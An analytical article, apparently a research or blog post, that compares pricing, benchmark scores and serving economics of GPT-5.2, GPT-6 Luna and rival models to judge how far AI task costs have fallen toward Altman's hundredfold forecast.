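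OpenAI seems unlikely to reverse the September cuts. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the GPT-6 Sol and Luna prices as permanent, not introductory. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.6 Sol's August price only as a promotion, guaranteed until 21 November, according to another forum thread, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. OpenAI could still raise the permanent prices, but that would be awkward for a company that has promised cheaper intelligence.

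List prices also don't reflect savings from using fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that the model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of professional tasks at about a third of the cost, with both models at medium effort. The blended price fell only 2.25-fold, so if the test had the same mix of input and output, the new model must have used about a quarter fewer tokens.

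### Caching, batches and fees for tools

Few customers pay exactly the list price. The largest discount is 90 per cent off cached input, which matters most to agents. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began charging 1.25 times the input price to store text in the cache.

If a developer sends the same text *n* times, the cost in multiples of the ordinary input price is:

*without caching: n*

*with caching: 1.25 + 0.1 × (n − 1)*

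Text that the developer never reuses therefore costs 25 per cent more, but reused text costs less. Sending the same text twice costs 1.35 times the ordinary price of sending it once, instead of 2, and sending it ten times costs 2.15 instead of 10.

OpenAI has since made caching cheaper for its larger models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it raised the discount on cached input from 90 to 95 per cent, which halved the price of those tokens to 10 cents and left other prices unchanged (*Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*). GPT-6.2 Astra has the same discount. The November change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra cut headline prices by 20 per cent, but it saves about 30 per cent for an agent with the token mix of the Kimi K3 coding experiments, where about 90 per cent of tokens were cached input. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that more requests now hit the cache by default,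 which lowers users' bills without changing list prices.

In this mix, a million tokens cost about 78 cents with GPT-5.2 and about 3.5 cents with GPT-6 Luna, including the charge for storing text. This 22-fold difference is close to the 24-fold difference in blended price.

OpenAI charges half the standard price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* describes two newer options, still in testing, that save customers 30 per cent if they give OpenAI two hours to finish a request and 40 per cent if they give it eight. At the batch rate, GPT-6 Luna's blended price is 10 cents, 48 times less than GPT-5.2's standard price. But this compares a slow service with a fast one, and the forecast should be judged on the same terms for both models.

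OpenAI charges more for long requests. According to its price page, when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, input costs twice as much and output one and a half times as much. The higher rates apply to the whole request, so with GPT-6 Luna, 272,000 tokens of fresh input cost 2.7 cents and 273,000 cost 5.5 cents.

The fees for tools may turn out to matter more. OpenAI charges one cent each time a model searches the web, whichever model it is. One cent also buys 100,000 input tokens from GPT-6 Luna. Suppose an agent does a job with 100,000 tokens in the coding mix and two web searches:

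| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 7.8 cents | 0.35 cents |
| Two web searches | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Total | 9.8 cents | 2.35 cents |

The tokens became 22 times cheaper, but the whole job became only about four times cheaper. Even if the tokens were free, the job would still cost 2 cents, a fifth of its original cost. Sales agents like those of the executive who questioned Altman presumably search the web a lot, so making their tasks 100 times cheaper would require cheaper searches as well as cheaper tokens.

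### Paying for speed

At the town hall, Altman said OpenAI had given little thought to producing the same output much faster at a higher price. Six months later the company was selling a similar option, Fast mode, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced Fast mode, which replaced an older service called Priority Processing, together with the Luna and Terra price cuts. The extra speed can help agents considerably, because a job with hundreds of steps has to wait for each one.

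Faster service than that costs much more. OpenAI's October rate card lists an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at six times the standard price. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the mode costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from then on. These services are still far short of the hundredfold gain in speed that Altman talked about.

Altman qualified his forecast by suggesting that OpenAI might have to choose between speed and cost, depending on what customers wanted. So far it has offered both speed and lower prices, which makes that tradeoff a weaker excuse if the forecast fails. GPT-6 Luna in Fast mode costs $0.20/$1.00, still 12 times less than GPT-5.2 at its standard speed. OpenAI says that the July version of Luna was nearly nine times as fast as comparable leading models of a year earlier, and much cheaper. Small models need less computing for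 each token, so they tend to be both faster and cheaper.

Customers' priorities also seem to have changed since January. By the end of July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that customers seemed much more interested in price. If that is right, the demand for lower prices that Altman said would make costs fall a very long way now exists.

### What customers actually paid

Ramp has the best public evidence on what businesses pay, because it can compare their bills with the tokens they used. Using Ramp's data, Fortune (2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by early September.

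The size of that drop is uncertain. Ramp's own post gives an average of 72 cents for April. Either the price fell by more than a third in a month or, more likely, Ramp calculated the two averages differently. Starting from 72 cents, the price had barely changed by September. Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) also cites Ramp's data, but its $2.50 figure is more than three times the April average in Ramp's own post, so it deserves little weight.

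Even the 41 per cent figure can't be used to test Altman's forecast, because the average covers whatever models businesses chose to use and falls when they switch to weaker ones. Fortune reports that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September, so some of the saving came from buying less capable AI.

The prices for individual models in Ramp's post show how little list prices say about bills:

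| Model | Blended list price | Paid in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $4.38 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | $11.25 | $1.42 |

GPT-5.5's list price was more than twice that of GPT-4o, but businesses paid 39 per cent less per token for it, probably because of caching. At GPT-5.5's list prices, with 90 per cent off cached input, the coding mix would cost about $1.86 per million tokens, close to what businesses paid. Companies probably use GPT-4o, an older model, more for single questions, which leave little to cache. The GPT-5.5 figure covers only about a week because OpenAI released the model on 23 April.

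In a post reprinted in the Star-Telegram, Ramp also reports that businesses paid 62 cents per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, against a list price of $3 for input, and attributes the gap to caching. Companies that reuse the same documents and instructions can draw more than 80 per cent of their input from the cache, while those that send new material each time draw less than 20 per cent. Ramp says this results in a fivefold difference in cost for the same model.

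### Why bills rose anyway

Complaints about budgets continued even though tokens had become cheaper, and Altman acknowledged them in June. In Ramp's data, the median business spent $2,246 a month on tokens and the average was $140,842. The average is 63 times the median because a small number of very heavy users account for most of the spending. According to Fortune, the top 1 per cent of spenders provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

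Bills can rise while the price of GPT-5.2-level work falls, because customers use more tokens and many switch to the newest model when it comes out. For most of 2026, switching meant paying a higher list price.

Suppose a firm used a billion tokens a month on GPT-5.2 in January, in the three-to-one mix, and paid about $4,800. By late September it uses three billion, sends a fifth of them to GPT-6 Astra for its hardest problems and gives the rest to GPT-6 Luna:

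| | Tokens per month | Blended price per million | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in January | 1 billion | $4.81 | $4,812 |
| GPT-6 Astra in September | 0.6 billion | $20.00 | $12,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna in September | 2.4 billion | $0.20 | $480 |

The firm's bill has risen 2.6-fold, to $12,480, even though its average price per token has fallen by 14 per cent and Luna's tokens cost 24 times less than GPT-5.2's did. Nearly all of the bill is for Astra. If the firm had used Luna for everything, it would have paid $600.

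Total spending levelled off after the summer price cuts. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says spending grew by 1.5 per cent across August and September, down from 42 per cent in July, while the number of tokens kept rising. Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Fortune that the slowdown was a "crack in the AI thesis". Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, later found that spending reached a new peak in October but was only 1.65 per cent higher than in September.

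Total spending hardly grew in these months despite a large price cut, which doesn't fit Altman's claim that demand rises more than proportionally when the price of intelligence drops. A few months may be too short a test, since companies need time to build products around a cheaper model. But if usage keeps growing only about as fast as prices fall, further cuts will bring OpenAI little or no extra revenue, and the company will have less reason to make the remaining fourfold cut in Luna's price.

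## Whether the cheaper models match GPT-5.2

GPT-6 Luna costs 24 times less per token than GPT-5.2, but this counts towards Altman's forecast only if the model can do the same work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the independent tests that allow a fair comparison, though it is probably worse at handling very long documents. There is less evidence on GPT-6 Luna, but it suggests that the model is slightly weaker than its predecessor and probably still at GPT-5.2's level for most work.

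### GPT-5.2's scores

OpenAI published about 40 scores for GPT-5.2 at launch. These cover the abilities that matter most to developers:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2's score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produce professional work, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation | 70.9% wins or ties against professionals |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix realistic problems in software written in four languages | 55.6% |
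| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems in Python software | 80.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer PhD-level science questions | 92.4% |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 40.3% |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | Solve the hardest problems in the set | 14.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions in many subjects, without tools | 34.5% |
| Tau2-bench Telecom | Resolve a simulated customer's support requests, using tools | 98.7% |
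| MRCRv2, 8 needles | Reproduce one of eight similar answers hidden in a very long conversation | 77.0% at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens |

GDPval comes closest to the work that businesses pay for. It covers 44 occupations in nine industries, and human experts compare the model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 won 49.8 per cent of these comparisons and tied another 21.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the model did the work for less than 1 per cent of the professionals' cost. By that estimate, if a professional charged $500 for a financial model, GPT-5.2 would produce one for under $5, and a hundredfold price cut would bring that below 5 cents.

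OpenAI ran GDPval at "heavy" effort, the highest setting in its ChatGPT Pro subscription, and the other tests at xhigh. A cheaper model therefore has to match GPT-5.2's best performance.

A cheaper model also has to match GPT-5.2 under the same test conditions, because results vary with who runs the test. LLMBase, a site that republishes Artificial Analysis' scores, gives GPT-5.2 at xhigh 90.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 35.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, both close to OpenAI's figures, but only 84.8 per cent on Tau2. OpenAI had added a short instruction to help the model with the telecom tasks, which may explain some of the gap. For software repair, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* notes that GPT-5.2 was further behind its rivals on the official SWE-bench site than OpenAI's score suggested. OpenAI also later found that roughly 30 per cent of the tasks in another test, SWE-Bench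 Pro, were broken, according to LM Market Cap's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

### An index that keeps changing

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single Intelligence Index. GPT-5.2 at xhigh scored 73 at launch, the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In January 2026 the company replaced some of the easier tests, and GPT-5.2's score dropped to 51, which was still the highest of any model (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*). By July, LLMBase listed the same model at 42.2.

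Further changes followed. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 when OpenAI released it on 3 September and 53 six days later, when Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) used a newer version of the index. The scores that bear on Luna are:

| Version of the index | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | GPT-6 Astra (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At GPT-5.2's launch | 73 | – | – |
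| v4.0, January 2026 | 51 | – | – |
| v4.1, July 2026 | 42 | 51 | – |
| v4.1.1, early September | – | 52 | 61 |
| Later version, September | – | 38 | 53 |
| v5, October | – | – | 57 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. On the July version, Luna scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.2. Luna's July score of 51 equals GPT-5.2's January score and is far below GPT-5.2's original 73, but those GPT-5.2 scores come from earlier versions.

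That lead depends on the 42.2 being a v4.1 score. LLMBase does not state the version, but v4.1 was current at the time, and the figure does not fit either of the earlier versions. There is also weak support from a related model, the programming variant GPT-5.2 Codex. It scored 29 at xhigh in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2 Codex (Xhigh)*, nine points below the 38 Luna received on the later version. If those two scores come from the same version, the gap hardly changed when the tests became harder.

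### How Luna and Sol compare

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, provides a second independent comparison. Its tests have kept the same names and scales all year, so the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* are comparable with GPT-5.2's.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 42 (xhigh) | 51 (max) | – | – |
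| ARC-AGI-1 | 86.2% (xhigh) | 90.7% | family score only | family score only |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% (xhigh) | 59.6% | family score only | family score only |
| GDPval | 70.9% (heavy) | – | – | – |
| MRCRv2, 8 needles, 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | 77.0% (xhigh) | – | – | – |

Dashes mark where comparable evidence is missing. ARC Prize does not give the effort setting for Luna's results. On the Artificial Analysis index, Luna's max setting is one step above xhigh. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists Luna at 50 with xhigh effort and 52 with max, so Luna would be well ahead of GPT-5.2 at either setting.

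It is harder to tell whether GPT-6 Luna matches GPT-5.2. ARC Prize lists only one result for the GPT-6 family, 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which must come from the best model, so it can't be used to judge the cheapest. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Sol and Luna were better than their predecessors in nearly all respects, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better*. But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) found only one independent measurement on launch day, which showed no change in Sol's ability and a decline in Luna's.

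GPT-6 Luna probably matches GPT-5.2 on average. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.2, so GPT-6 Luna could score several points below its predecessor and still match GPT-5.2. This is an inference from GPT-5.6 Luna's score, which was measured directly.

GPT-6 Sol is clearly better than GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts it one point above GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59 in July, when GPT-5.2 was at 42. GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced it a week later, scored 94.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But Sol costs nearly as much per token as GPT-5.2, so it matters to the forecast mainly as a fallback for work that Luna can't do.

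### Where Luna may fall short

The cheaper models are most likely to fall short on long documents. On MRCRv2, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.3 per cent with conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 scored 77.0 per cent, but on conversations half that length, so the comparison puts Luna at a disadvantage. But length alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8 per cent with conversations of up to a million tokens. Luna may not be able to replace GPT-5.2 for a firm that feeds a model hundreds of pages of contracts at a time.

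It is unclear whether Luna matches GPT-5.2 on factual accuracy. OpenAI found that 93.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers to a sample of ChatGPT questions were free of errors with web search, and 88.0 per cent without it, but there is no matching figure for Luna. Small models usually store fewer facts than large ones, and even the larger GPT-6 models often give a wrong answer when they lack the right one. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which roughly measures how often this happens, was 60 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 54 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents that can look things up will make fewer of these errors than a chatbot working from memory.

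There is no good comparison for writing either, though GPT-5.2's prose sets a low bar.

The evidence that cheaper models match GPT-5.2 as agents is indirect but mostly favourable. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well a model carries out jobs by typing commands into a computer. According to LM Market Cap, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.5 per cent on it, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent. Luna also scored 75 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, five points below GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, 2026).

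OpenAI has acted on results like these. In July it began moving Auto-review, a feature of its ChatGPT app and its Codex programming tool, from GPT-5.4 to Luna, and expected the cost to fall roughly tenfold (Latent Space, 2026). Luna's list prices were 12.5 times lower than GPT-5.4's for both input and output, so a tenfold saving would mean that Luna used about a quarter more tokens for the same job, unless OpenAI was rounding.

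However, OpenAI markets GPT-6 Luna for narrower work. Franzen describes it as the high-volume option for summarizing, extracting information and answering straightforward questions, while Sol is for building software and analyzing data. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 as a model for professional work and long-running agents. The executive who questioned Altman wanted agents that find customers and sell to them, which involves both simple tasks and long-running work. Luna could probably read the web pages and sort the leads, but the benchmarks don't show whether it could run a whole sales campaign as reliably as GPT-5.2.

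### What the same work costs

*OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that running the whole Artificial Analysis index on GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort cost $1,294 at the model's launch. A 100-fold reduction would bring that to about $13.

Artificial Analysis now mostly gives the average cost of one task in the index instead, and its page *GPT-5.2 (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* doesn't list one for GPT-5.2. The average for GPT-5.6 Luna at max effort was 21 cents in July, before an 80 per cent price cut that month. The same tokens cost 4.2 cents after the cut.

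GPT-6 Astra offers a rough way to convert between the two measures. On v4.1.1 it cost $3,013 for the whole index and $1.67 per task (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*), a ratio of about 1,800. Applying that ratio to Luna gives

4.2 cents × 1,800 ≈ $76 for the whole index

$1,294 ÷ $76 ≈ 17

By this estimate, GPT-5.6 Luna did better than GPT-5.2 for about a seventeenth of the cost. The estimate could be far off, because the cost per task is a weighted average and the ratio will differ from model to model. GPT-5.2's result also comes from an older set of tests, which probably makes the saving look too small, since newer versions of the index have cost more to run. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task at max effort rose from $1.67 to $3.26 by late September and to $6.24 on v5, although OpenAI hadn't changed its price.

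A more cautious estimate starts from token use. In July, Luna's list prices were exactly a fifth of Sol's, and its cost per task was almost exactly a fifth (21 cents against $1.04). Luna therefore did not need noticeably more tokens than the larger model, which had been the main worry about using small models for this kind of work. If GPT-5.2 would also have used about as many tokens as Luna, the saving per task is 10.7-fold, the same as the saving per token, and it is larger if GPT-5.2 would have used more.

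GPT-6 Luna halved the input price again and cut the output price by a factor of 2.4. If it uses as many tokens as its predecessor, running the whole index would cost $32 to $38, or 34 to 41 times less than with GPT-5.2. The cost would then have to fall by another factor of 2.4 to 2.9 to reach $13.

Customers may already be able to get some of that by turning the effort down. Luna at max effort is better than GPT-5.2, so a customer who wants only GPT-5.2's quality is paying for more than they need. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna costs about 1 cent per task on v4.1.1, or roughly $18 for the whole index. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the total would fall to about $8.

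The loss in quality at low effort varies by model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on a late v4 version of the index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points less at low effort than at max, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points less. On the July version, a 10-point drop would leave GPT-5.6 Luna at 41, about level with GPT-5.2's 42, while a 20-point drop would leave it at 31. A customer who picks the right effort setting could therefore already match GPT-5.2 on this index at a hundredth of the cost, but confirming this would require Luna's scores at each effort level.

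### OpenAI's "6 cents on the dollar"

OpenAI made its own claim about cost per task when it cut Luna's price on 30 July. It said that Luna matched models that had been at the frontier a year earlier, and that a task costing a dollar with those models cost about 6 cents with Luna. That is a fall of

1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 17-fold in a year

This is faster than the 10.9-fold annual drop that the forecast requires. If this rate continued from the town hall to the end of 2027, costs would fall about 230-fold.

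OpenAI did not name the older models or the test. The older models can't have included GPT-5.2, which did not exist in July 2025, so the match with the 17-fold estimate above is a coincidence. The claim is best read as evidence of how fast costs are falling in general.

How fast the price appears to have fallen depends heavily on the date of the comparison. OpenAI made the claim on the day it cut Luna's price fivefold. A day earlier, the same comparison would have given about 30 cents on the dollar, only a 3.3-fold fall in a year.

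In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Luna beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at an estimated cost nearly 99 per cent lower. That is close to a hundredfold difference, but the comparison is between two models on sale at the same time. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was among the most expensive models available. It also scored about nine points higher than Luna on the Artificial Analysis index, so a customer who needed Fable 5's full ability couldn't have got it at Luna's price.

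### Cheap models from other companies

If the forecast covers the whole market, Luna has several competitors. Most of these prices come from Franzen's comparison in September. The price of DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, an open-weight model from July, comes from Willison (2026), who thought it might be the best-value model at the time.

| Model | List price | Blended | Compared with GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 |
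|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75/$14 | $4.81 | | 52.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, Contributor rate | $0.10/$0.20 | $0.13 | 38 times lower | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | $0.14/$0.27 | $0.17 | 28 times lower | 61.4% |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.14/$0.28 | $0.18 | 28 times lower | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.20 | 24 times lower | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15/$0.60 | $0.26 | 18 times lower | 72.9% |
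| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak hours | $0.30/$1.20 | $0.53 | 9 times lower | 72.9% |

Meta's price is the lowest, but it is a special rate. The same models ordinarily cost $1.25/$4.25, only 2.4 times less than GPT-5.2. The word "Contributor" suggests that customers give Meta something in return, perhaps the use of their data. A company that handles its clients' sales records might not be able to offer that. The models are probably good enough. An earlier version, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, level with GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

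The best evidence is for DeepSeek's two Flash models, which both beat GPT-5.2 on the two sets of ARC puzzles. V4.1-Flash beat it by 20 points on the harder set. But DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak hours, and the always-on agents the executive wanted would have to run during those hours too. They would cost somewhere between 9 and 18 times less. MiMo-V2.6-Flash is as cheap as the older DeepSeek model, but without comparable scores it can't count towards the forecast.

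A single test is not enough to establish that a cheaper model matches GPT-5.2. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, tied with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, which would make it look like a cheap replacement for GPT-5.2. But it scored only 42.4 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ten points below GPT-5.2.

Open-weight models have also done worse on tests they can't have seen. When Artificial Analysis introduced v5 of its index in October, with 60 per cent of it using private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. An October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, against 58 for the leader, and completed only 13 per cent of the scientific research tasks, against 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this is because the new tests are harder, but it is still a reason to trust DeepSeek's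 results on older public tests a little less. GPT-5.2 has no v5 score, so the new index can't show whether DeepSeek is still ahead.

### The cut so far

The size of the cut by early December 2026 depends on which reading of the forecast one uses:

| Reading | Cheapest model that qualifies | Cut since GPT-5.2's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, starting from GPT-5.2 Pro, ARC puzzles only | GPT-5.6 Luna | 128 times |
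| Price per token, any company | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 28 times |
| OpenAI's price per token, direct evidence of a match | GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.7 times |
| OpenAI's price per token, probable match | GPT-6 Luna | 24 times |
| OpenAI's cost per task, direct evidence of a match | GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 to 17 times |
| OpenAI's cost per task, probable match | GPT-6 Luna | 24 to 41 times |
| OpenAI's price per token, no loss of any ability | GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.2 to 2.4 times |
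| OpenAI's serving cost | unknown | unknown |

The forecast came true in July on its easiest reading, which takes GPT-5.2 Pro as the baseline. Pro scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 54.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 Luna beat the first score narrowly and the second comfortably, and its price of $0.20/$1.20 per million input/output tokens is less than a hundredth of Pro's. This is a weak success because Pro was poor value. It cost $15.72 per task on ARC-AGI-2, while the standard GPT-5.2 scored only 1.3 points less for $1.90.

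Under the strictest reading of Altman's forecast, there has been almost no progress, because a model must be at least as good as GPT-5.2 at everything, including very long documents. If Luna is worse than GPT-5.2 on those documents, customers who need them have to pay for Terra or Sol. That matters for some firms, but most jobs don't involve hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Altman didn't promise that a single model would replace GPT-5.2 in every use.

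The reading that best fits the exchange at the town hall is that Altman meant the cost per task of using OpenAI's models. The best single estimate is that this cost has fallen about 24-fold. That assumes GPT-6 Luna kept enough of its predecessor's lead to match GPT-5.2 and needs about as many tokens for the same work. A job that cost a developer a dollar in January would now cost about 4 cents, if it is the kind of job Luna can do and most of the bill is for tokens.

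## Where further savings could come from

If GPT-6 Luna matches GPT-5.2, its price has to fall about another 4.2-fold to complete the hundredfold cut. Savings can come from several places, and they multiply:

*cost per task = tokens per task × computing per token × cost of computing ÷ (1 − margin)*

If OpenAI halves both the tokens per task and the computing per token, each task costs a quarter as much to serve. Customers benefit only if OpenAI also lowers the price. Otherwise, the savings increase OpenAI's margin, which is the share of the price it keeps after paying to run the model.

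### Why large batches make tokens cheap

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) from memory and then do about two arithmetic operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the chip time this takes. It assumes a single chip and short requests:

*chip time per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and 2N ÷ C*

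*N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes needed to store each one, *B* the speed of the memory and *C* the speed of the arithmetic. The batch size, *b*, is the number of requests the chip handles at once. The chip reads the parameters from memory once for the whole batch, so the reading time per request shrinks as the batch grows, but the arithmetic time per request doesn't.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, running on an H100, a chip from Nvidia that rents for about $2 an hour. At the chip's rated speeds, the formula gives:

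| Batch size | Reading time per token | Arithmetic time per token | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 0.016 ms | $2.69 |
| 30 | 0.16 ms | 0.016 ms | $0.09 |
| 303 | 0.016 ms | 0.016 ms | $0.009 |

Batches larger than 303 save nothing more, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Real costs are higher, since chips don't reach their rated speeds and long requests need extra memory. OpenAI has enough traffic to fill large batches, so GPT-5.2's launch price presumably already reflected most of this 300-fold saving.

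### Smaller and sparser models

Both parts of the formula are proportional to the number of parameters, so a model a tenth of the size costs about a tenth as much per token. But it is hard to make the small model good enough. One method is distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate a large one. Another is to train the small model for much longer than would make sense if training were the only cost. This can save money because a company pays for training once but pays for serving with every request. If an extra $50 million of training halves the serving cost, it pays for itself once the company has served requests that would otherwise have cost $100 million.

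AI now does some of this work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders have to infer the saving from smaller models using prices. o3-mini roughly matched o1 on several tests, and its tokens cost 13.6 times less. GPT-6 Luna's tokens cost 20 times less than GPT-6 Sol's. Margins may differ between models, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but they make a tenfold saving plausible.

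A company can also make a model sparse by dividing some of its parameters into many blocks, called "experts", and using only a few of them for each token. If the experts hold 90 per cent of the parameters and the model uses one expert in eight, each token needs 10 + 90 ÷ 8, or about 21, per cent of the arithmetic it would need if the model used every parameter.

The saving in memory reading mostly disappears in large batches, because different requests need different experts. If requests choose experts at random, a batch of one reads an eighth of the experts and a batch of 32 reads about 99 per cent. Sparse models therefore suit companies with enough traffic to spread that reading over many requests. Erdil estimated that DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, would cost $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens per second, and that Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, would cost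 $1.31 at about half the speed.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits also reduces costs. In the same cost model, cutting Llama 3 70B's parameters from 16 bits to 4 lowers the cost from 70 to 23 cents per million tokens. Going below 4 bits offers much less gain, since a 2-bit parameter can take only four values.

### Better serving software

The best-documented recent savings come from OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), which its engineers published the day before the July price cuts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. The new kernels cut the cost of serving by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on speculative decoding, which made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. Together these come to

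1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) × 1.15 = 1.25 × 1.15 ≈ 1.44-fold

After a 1.44-fold saving, a hundredfold cut would still need another 70-fold from everything else. The saving is probably smaller for agents, because the 15 per cent applies only to writing output and much of an agent's cost comes from input.

Speculative decoding works around the fact that a large model normally has to run once for every token it writes. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run. The large model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and the process starts again. The method doesn't reduce quality, because the checking rule preserves the large model's own probabilities. If the large model accepts each proposal with probability *a*, and the draft model proposes *k* tokens at a time, Erdil puts the average number of tokens per run at

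(1 − *a*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With an acceptance rate of 80 per cent and four proposed tokens, each round of drafting and checking produces an average of 2.95 tokens. If the draft model takes a tenth as long per token as the large model, generating text this way takes a little under half the usual time.

In this example, raising the acceptance rate from 80 to 89 per cent would produce a gain of about 15 per cent, like the one OpenAI reported. Accepting every drafted token would add only another 18 per cent. Longer drafts raise the maximum gain, but the large model rejects more of their tokens.

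OpenAI's engineers also improved load balancing, which sends each request to the machines best able to handle it. They wrote that this alone "dramatically reduced" costs but gave no figure.

The next day, OpenAI described its price cuts as passing these gains on to customers. A 1.44-fold saving more than covers the 20 per cent cut in Terra's price, but Luna's price fell fivefold. The remaining factor of about 3.5 must have come from savings OpenAI did not quantify, a thinner margin, or an initial price that was too high.

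### Fewer tokens per task

The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to its length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on training models to be concise, notes that long answers need more computing than this suggests, because the model also has to take account of all the earlier tokens when it generates each new one. Halving the length of an answer therefore saves slightly more than half the computing.

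A customer can sometimes save far more by changing the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the software handled memory. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

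OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarizes a long history. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI had not used the official test environment, which makes the score hard to compare with other companies' results. OpenAI's two runs still show how much the old software wasted. Customers of ChatGPT and Codex will see no new saving, because OpenAI already used both settings in those products.

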